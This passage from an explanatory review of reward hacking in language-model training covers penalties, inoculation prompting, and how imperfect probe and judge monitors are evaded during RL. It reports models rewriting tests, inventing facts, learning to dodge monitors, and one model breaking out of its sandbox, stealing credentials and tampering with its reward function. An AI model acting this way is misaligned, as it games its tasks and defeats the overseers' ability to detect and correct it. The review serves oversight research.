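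In this model, penalising changes to the test and the puzzle also reduced a different kind of cheating, which is evidence against the idea that a penalty merely redirects a fixed tendency to cheat. The reduction was incomplete, since 15 per cent is still five times the original rate on HumanEval. Another language model identified the hacks in these exercises, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones, so these rates are less certain than those for the arithmetic task.

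These exercises had no penalty of their own. They show how the habit transferred to a new setting, but not what the model would have done if hard-coding had been an option without a penalty during training.

### What reliable detection requires

Khalifa and colleagues defined a hack by comparing the proxy reward with the true reward, so the penalty depended on knowing which answers were hacks. They note that a program could find the same hacks by checking which parts of the files had changed. If the test and the puzzle are intact, an answer that passes must be correct.

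The check has to cover both the test file and the target file. Every Qwen2.5-3B hack changed the target and left the test unmodified, so a program that inspected only the test would have missed them all. A model penalised for rewriting the test might switch to changing the target, for the same reason that hack B replaced hack A.

Khalifa and colleagues present the penalty as less demanding than training directly on the true reward, because it requires only a detector for tampering and not a judgement of each answer. In this task, though, the two requirements are almost the same. A program that detects every hack could give each one a reward of 0 instead of letting it keep part of the point, and every answer that passed the test would then earn exactly its true reward.

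The designer could also restore the original test and puzzle before scoring, which would make editing them pointless. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the test in a read-only file, separate from the one the model writes. A penalty is more useful for hacks that a designer can detect but can't block, such as hard-coded answers that a person reading the code would recognise. Detecting those takes judgement, and training against a fallible monitor can reward a model for evading it.

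The model in *Countdown-Code* could edit the test but not the penalty, and it could not conceal an edit. Like Metoyer's result with the reset button, this result therefore supports the hypothesis that a fixed penalty reduces cheating, but only in settings without a second way to escape the penalty.

### Permission and prohibition

Inoculation prompting takes nearly the opposite approach to a penalty. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. For instance, to keep a model from learning to cheat on tests, they add an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes. The model can then learn to cheat when asked, rather than whenever cheating would work.

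In *Countdown-Code*, both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly all attempts while the prompt described the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed the description. Unlike a penalty, this method doesn't require the designer to know which answers are hacks. But the model spends most of its training earning reward for hacks, so it gets less practice at arithmetic, which may be why its true reward recovered only partly. The model has also learned to hack on request, and can still do so.

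Learning to hack rewards can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that the company had used in real training. According to Khalifa and colleagues, models that learned to hack these tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated settings. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up the result outside a company's own training environments and also reported some misalignment.

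According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training prompts that strictly warned against hacking led to far more misalignment, while prompts that permitted it greatly reduced misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model that hacks with permission is not breaking a rule, so it is less likely to associate hacking with deception and sabotage.

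A warning in a prompt is different from a penalty in the reward, so this is not necessarily evidence against penalising hacks. If the prompt forbids a hack that still earns full reward, training reinforces disobedience each time the hack succeeds. A reliable penalty removes the reward for disobeying. A strict prohibition with weak detection is the combination to avoid, because the model is then rewarded for breaking a rule it was given.

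### Models trained on tasks with known loopholes

The Anthropic study *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale what happens when hacks go unpunished. The researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate a training run in which the developer had made no great effort to prevent or detect hacking.

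After Hacker-Opus learned to reward hack, it behaved much worse in simulated computer security tests. It broke out of the sandbox meant to contain it, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus went ahead with an attack after confirming that the target appeared to be real. Before the hacking-prone training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

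It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. These two behaviours would do the most to weaken a penalty introduced only after such training, because the penalty would rely on a reward function and a monitor that the model had already been willing to attack. Qi and colleagues did not train a penalised copy for comparison, so they did not measure how much of this behaviour an early penalty would have prevented.

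Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a misaligned way to earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* notes that it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that Anthropic could change such answers by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible.

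This is relevant to Turner's argument that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents whose main goal is reward. In its written reasoning, Hacker-Opus expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score, and its behaviour changed when a grader was present. At least during graded tasks, it looks more like a reward seeker than Turner's rubbish-collecting robot does. The behaviour is also narrow, so a designer who tested the model only in ordinary conversations could miss it and conclude that the model was safe.

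Anthropic has responded to hacking in ways besides penalties. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the company found signs of hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of training. In April, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it reviewed them. More than 10 per cent of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or incorrect settings.

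Discarding the affected training resembles filtering, because it removes the effects of the hacks that training reinforced. Repairing the environments removes the reward for hacking. Either can work without a penalty, but both require someone to notice the problem, and the review shows that many faulty environments had gone into use. Qi and colleagues expect hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend that developers search environments for loopholes, monitor training transcripts and use inoculation prompting to limit the harm from hacks they miss.

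When a monitor finds hacks during training, developers must also decide how to use its results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company built a new classifier for its higher-risk training environments while they were paused for several weeks. The company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

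## When does a penalty teach evasion instead?

A penalty teaches evasion when a monitor misses some versions of a hack more often than others and the model can learn to produce those versions. In *Countdown-Code*, the designer could identify every hack, so every version was penalized. Most monitors make mistakes, and training reinforces the hacks they miss.

Unlike tampering, evasion leaves the reward channel intact. The monitor reads the model's real answer but wrongly classifies it as honest, so the penalty program correctly deducts nothing. Locking the program or the penalty's weight doesn't prevent evasion, because both are already working as intended.

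### Three tasks with known loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks where it could cheat. The model could not alter the penalty, so the study tests what a fixed penalty does when detection is unreliable.

| Task | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the tests |
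| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biography | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted double | Invent facts |

The coding hack is a form of tampering, because the model's answer can define a function that replaces the real tests. But the penalty comes from a separate program, which the hack doesn't affect.

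The researchers repeated each training run ten times, with the data in a different order each time. They counted a coding run as hacking if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones. They also counted runs in which correct answers fell below about 6 per cent, less than half the original model's rate, because some penalised models stopped solving problems altogether.

The baselines for the monitored models were the original model, a model trained without the loophole, and a model trained with the loophole but no monitor. In the coding task, every unmonitored run hacked, so a penalty could reduce the number of hacking runs but not increase it. The coding results therefore can't show whether penalties ever make hacking more common.

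### Real monitors and random ones

One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Wong and colleagues trained it on examples of deception unrelated to the coding task. The other was a judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B, which read each answer along with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. A flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as the model could earn by passing the tests.

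The judge was right on about 86 per cent of a fixed set of coding answers, and the probe on about 76 per cent. Most runs with either penalty still produced hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than the model trained without the loophole.

The researchers also simulated less accurate monitors by flipping a random share of the correct labels, which gave the model no pattern of errors to exploit. At 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, these simulated monitors suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

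Suppose a hack comes in two forms, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of form A and 20 per cent of form B. If two thirds of the hacks are form A, the monitor catches 67 per cent overall, the same as the judge's detection rate on the fixed set. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty, so after the penalty form A earns 0.8 on average and form B earns 2.9. Training therefore favours form B, and as form A disappears, the detection rate falls to 20 per cent even though the monitor hasn't changed. If a monitor misses a third of hacks at random, every form earns about 1.5 points on average, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

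In the first three runs with the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. Wong and colleagues also showed answers from those runs to three other judges that had played no part in the training, and those judges' accuracy had fallen by 30 to 34 per cent. A second judge used to check the first may therefore miss the same hacks, although the researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might catch more.

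The judges' accuracy before training also poorly predicted which would work best. GLM 5.1 scored about 85 per cent on the fixed set, slightly below Qwen3 235B, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, against 12.7 per cent with Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen but made GLM 5.1 worse.

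### How a probe loses accuracy

A model can get past a probe by producing hacks that the probe already misses. Training can also change the model's activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues measured this change by scoring each answer twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. In the runs with a probe penalty, hacks that the probe already missed became common first, and the activations shifted afterwards.

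This shift makes the probe less useful whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove that training specifically worked against the probe. Training on successful hacks might change how a model represents them even without a monitor.

A probe trained on the actual hack worked much better. The researchers collected answers from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them, and used it as a penalty when they repeated those runs with the same data order. The model did not hack in any of the repeated runs, and its activations showed no shift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but in those runs its scores fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least as much as with the ordinary probe. Completing a run, training a probe on its hacks and then repeating the run would be impractical for most developers.

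### Tests with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic errors more directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. A random error was equally likely whatever the model wrote, while a systematic error depended on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

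Moderate random errors by the checker slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to use another format. Accepting incorrect answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, leaving the models little to learn from. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like answers with made-up results, and their accuracy collapsed.

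The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted close answers to accept only those on one side of the correct value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. The one-sided error apparently pushed them towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

This experiment rewarded correct answers rather than penalizing hacks, but it suggests that missed hacks are worse than false alarms. A missed hack is like a wrong answer that the checker accepts, because the model gets a reward it shouldn't, while a false alarm is like a correct answer that the checker rejects. If the comparison holds, a monitor that catches more hacks may be preferable even if it also flags more honest work.

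Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from a survey of 58 studies that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors can still do harm. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, but its controlled experiments used random errors and didn't model persistent blind spots.

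### Expected rewards under a 90 per cent monitor

Even random errors matter if they make hacking pay better than honest work. Wong and colleagues calculate the average reward for each in the coding task, using a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time. A hack that escapes the monitor earns 3.5 points, and one that the monitor catches earns 0.5 after the penalty. By the time hacking becomes common, the model solves about 35 per cent of the problems it attempts honestly. The average rewards are

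hacking: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

trying honestly: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The second figure assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of all honest attempts, whether or not they solve the problem. The same arithmetic gives the averages for other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy of the monitor | Hacking | Trying honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
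| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

At 70 per cent accuracy, hacking earns more reward than not hacking, so these averages give no reason to expect such a monitor to prevent it. The simulated 70 per cent monitor did at least as well as the real ones, but the real ones did poorly.

Gupta and Joshi describe the effect of random errors with Youden's index J, which is the share of hacks a monitor catches minus the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. A penalty P lowers the average reward for hacking by JP more than it lowers the average reward for honest work. In this example, hacking earns 1.95 points more than an honest attempt when there is no penalty. If the monitor is 90 per cent accurate, J is 0.8 and a 3-point penalty reduces that advantage by 2.4 points, which is enough to remove it. At 70 per cent accuracy, J is 0.4 and the same penalty reduces it by only 1.2 points. At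 50 per cent accuracy, J is 0, so a penalty of any size leaves the advantage unchanged.

The comparison also depends on how hard the problems are. With the 90 per cent monitor, an honest attempt scores more on average than a hack only if the model solves more than 20 per cent of the problems, which is roughly its success rate at the start of training. On a problem it can't solve, it averages 0.8 points by hacking and 0.2 by making an honest attempt. These averages are only a guide to what training will do, because GRPO compares answers to the same problem with each other.

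### Larger and more frequent penalties

Wong and colleagues tested penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points with the probe. The reward rules suggest why the size mattered. An honest failure earns 0.5 points, while a hack that the monitor catches earns 2 points with the 1.5-point penalty. With the 3-point penalty, both earn 0.5, so training favors neither. Only the 6-point penalty makes a caught hack earn less than an honest failure, at −2.5 points.

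They also changed how readily the probe flagged an answer. The three settings aimed at false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent on the probe's own data, but the rates on coding answers were quite different:

| Target false-alarm rate | Hacks detected | False alarms on coding answers | Gap closed by a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.2 points |
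| 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 1.4 points |

The last column gives Youden's index for the measured rates. A 3-point penalty would not close the 1.95-point gap from the earlier example at any of the three settings. A 6-point penalty would close it at the second and third settings, as long as the detection rates didn't change during training.

Across these variations, hacking was less common when the penalty made up a larger part of the reward. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's relative size by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the model's other rewards. The correlation between this ratio and the share of runs that hacked or collapsed was −0.65. Small or infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking, because it still produced a high reward after the deductions, even without evading the penalty.

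*HACKTRACE* (2026), an experiment that penalised Qwen3-8B for taking shortcuts in coding, also found that strong penalties suppressed cheating and weak ones did not. The monitor's quality mattered too. Later in training, at the same penalty weight, the model cheated in 0 per cent of attempts with the *HACKTRACE* monitor and in 50.9 per cent with a monitor based on self-reports. The comparison covered six pairs of runs. At half that weight, the *HACKTRACE* monitor did worse than the self-report monitor.

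In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the more the probe's penalty dominated the reward, the more the model's activations shifted to lower the probe's scores, though this correlation was weaker (0.24 in absolute value). The worst results came from a penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to 6 points, so most answers lost points. In 40 per cent of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers.

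GRPO's group comparison helps explain this collapse. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, and the monitor flags 15 of them. The remaining answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size, although it is no better as a solution. If this happens often enough, the model learns to avoid flags instead of solving problems. Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs collapsed this way, and two of those used a different reward scheme.

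A model can learn to lower a probe's scores without ever hacking. In one run at the most sensitive setting, the probe initially flagged about 60 per cent of the model's answers, all of them wrongly. By step 400, it flagged almost none. The run would have looked like a complete success, with no hacking and few false alarms. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on hacks from other runs, using the trained model's activations, it detected only 48 per cent, down from 89 per cent before training.

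Each false alarm lowered the reward for an honest answer, so training favoured changes that reduced the probe's score. If the model had discovered the hack later, the probe would have been less likely to detect it.

### Dropping flagged answers

A designer can drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. The model then gets neither a reward nor a penalty for those answers, although in this experiment a separate term still kept it close to the original model. With probes, screening completely prevented the shift in activations, because lowering the probe's score gave an answer no advantage over the others. But the model still learned hacks that the probe already missed, and screening gave no benefit with the judge.

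Four of the ten runs still hacked even when the researchers used the correct labels to drop every hack from the training data. This is because an answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count as a hack, so it stayed in the data and earned the full reward. Answers that replaced the tests and still failed stayed in too. Training could therefore reinforce replacing the tests, which produced a hack whenever the model's solution was wrong.

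Screening only removed the reward for full hacks, whereas a penalty would have deducted points for them and given the model a reason to avoid the habit. Filtering worked better in *Countdown-Code*, where Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before the model imitated the examples.

Dropping too many answers also leaves less to learn from. If the monitor removes 12 of the 16 answers to a problem, the update depends on the remaining four, and one undetected hack can strongly influence it. Wong and colleagues still recommend screening for probes, with a setting sensitive enough to also catch many incomplete hacks.

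### Easier problems

Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. The original model solved about 20 per cent of the problems in the standard coding set. Wong and colleagues made two easier sets of the same size, on which it solved 38 and 49 per cent. On the easiest set, hacking occurred in 60 per cent of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them on the standard set. Hacking also began an average of 70 steps later, and the trained models solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems.

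One reason may be that a hack is reinforced less when many honest answers succeed. Suppose 3 of the 16 answers to a hard problem are honest solutions, one is an undetected hack and the rest fail. The hack's advantage is then +1.73. If an easier problem has 8 honest solutions, one hack and 7 failures, the hack's advantage is only +0.88. Honest solutions get the same advantage as the hack in each group, but the easier problem has more of them, so they get a larger share of the reinforcement.

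To test whether easier problems only delay hacking, the researchers extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking and performance barely changed, so a short delay is an unlikely explanation, although they didn't extend the runs on the other sets. A designer can't always choose easier problems, since the purpose of training may be to solve the hard ones.

### Improved monitors in the other two tasks

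Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and with the probes they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. The table gives the change in hacking compared with unmonitored training, in percentage points:

| Task | Ordinary probe | Improved probe | Improved judge |
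|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | No reduction | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biography | No reduction | −9 | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved monitors brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The model's agreement with physicians fell by 1.2 points with the probe and didn't fall with the judge. To reach that level of hacking, the probe needed a setting that caught 75 per cent of hacks in a test set, up from 18 per cent at its original setting, but wrongly flagged 48 per cent of honest answers, up from 10 per cent. With so many false alarms, a penalty would have punished much of the model's honest work, whereas dropping the flagged answers only reduced the amount of training data.

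The improved judge eliminated hacking in the biography task, but the biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained without the loophole. On average, evidence supported 32 per cent of their claims, compared with 49 per cent for the clean model, 23 per cent before training and 11 per cent after unmonitored training. Most of the improvement came from the more capable judge and the greater sensitivity. The probe caught 68 per cent of invented facts in its own data but only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged during training. Dropping flagged answers and using easier subjects made hacking slightly more common with this probe.

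In the ICML abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and colleagues report that hacking in these two tasks fell from between 70 and 100 per cent to 0. In the full paper, they claim only that some of the interventions reduced hacking to its level before training. They also conclude that no method completely prevented hacking without affecting performance, though the improved judge in the medical task came close.

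### One small model and known loopholes

These results all come from one 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model might find more ways to evade a monitor, or it might solve more problems honestly and have less reason to hack. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found that the outcome of training against an activation monitor depends on how strong the detector is, how much pressure there is to optimise against it, and how closely training holds the model to its original behaviour. A penalty that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, even with the same probe.

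The model also answered without writing out its reasoning, so the experiment can't show what happens when a monitor reads a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions while continuing to hack.

Wong and colleagues knew each loophole in advance and could measure hacking without relying on the monitor they were testing. A developer who doesn't know the loopholes may see only the number of flagged answers. In the run without hacks, that number fell almost to zero while the probe lost its ability to detect hacks.
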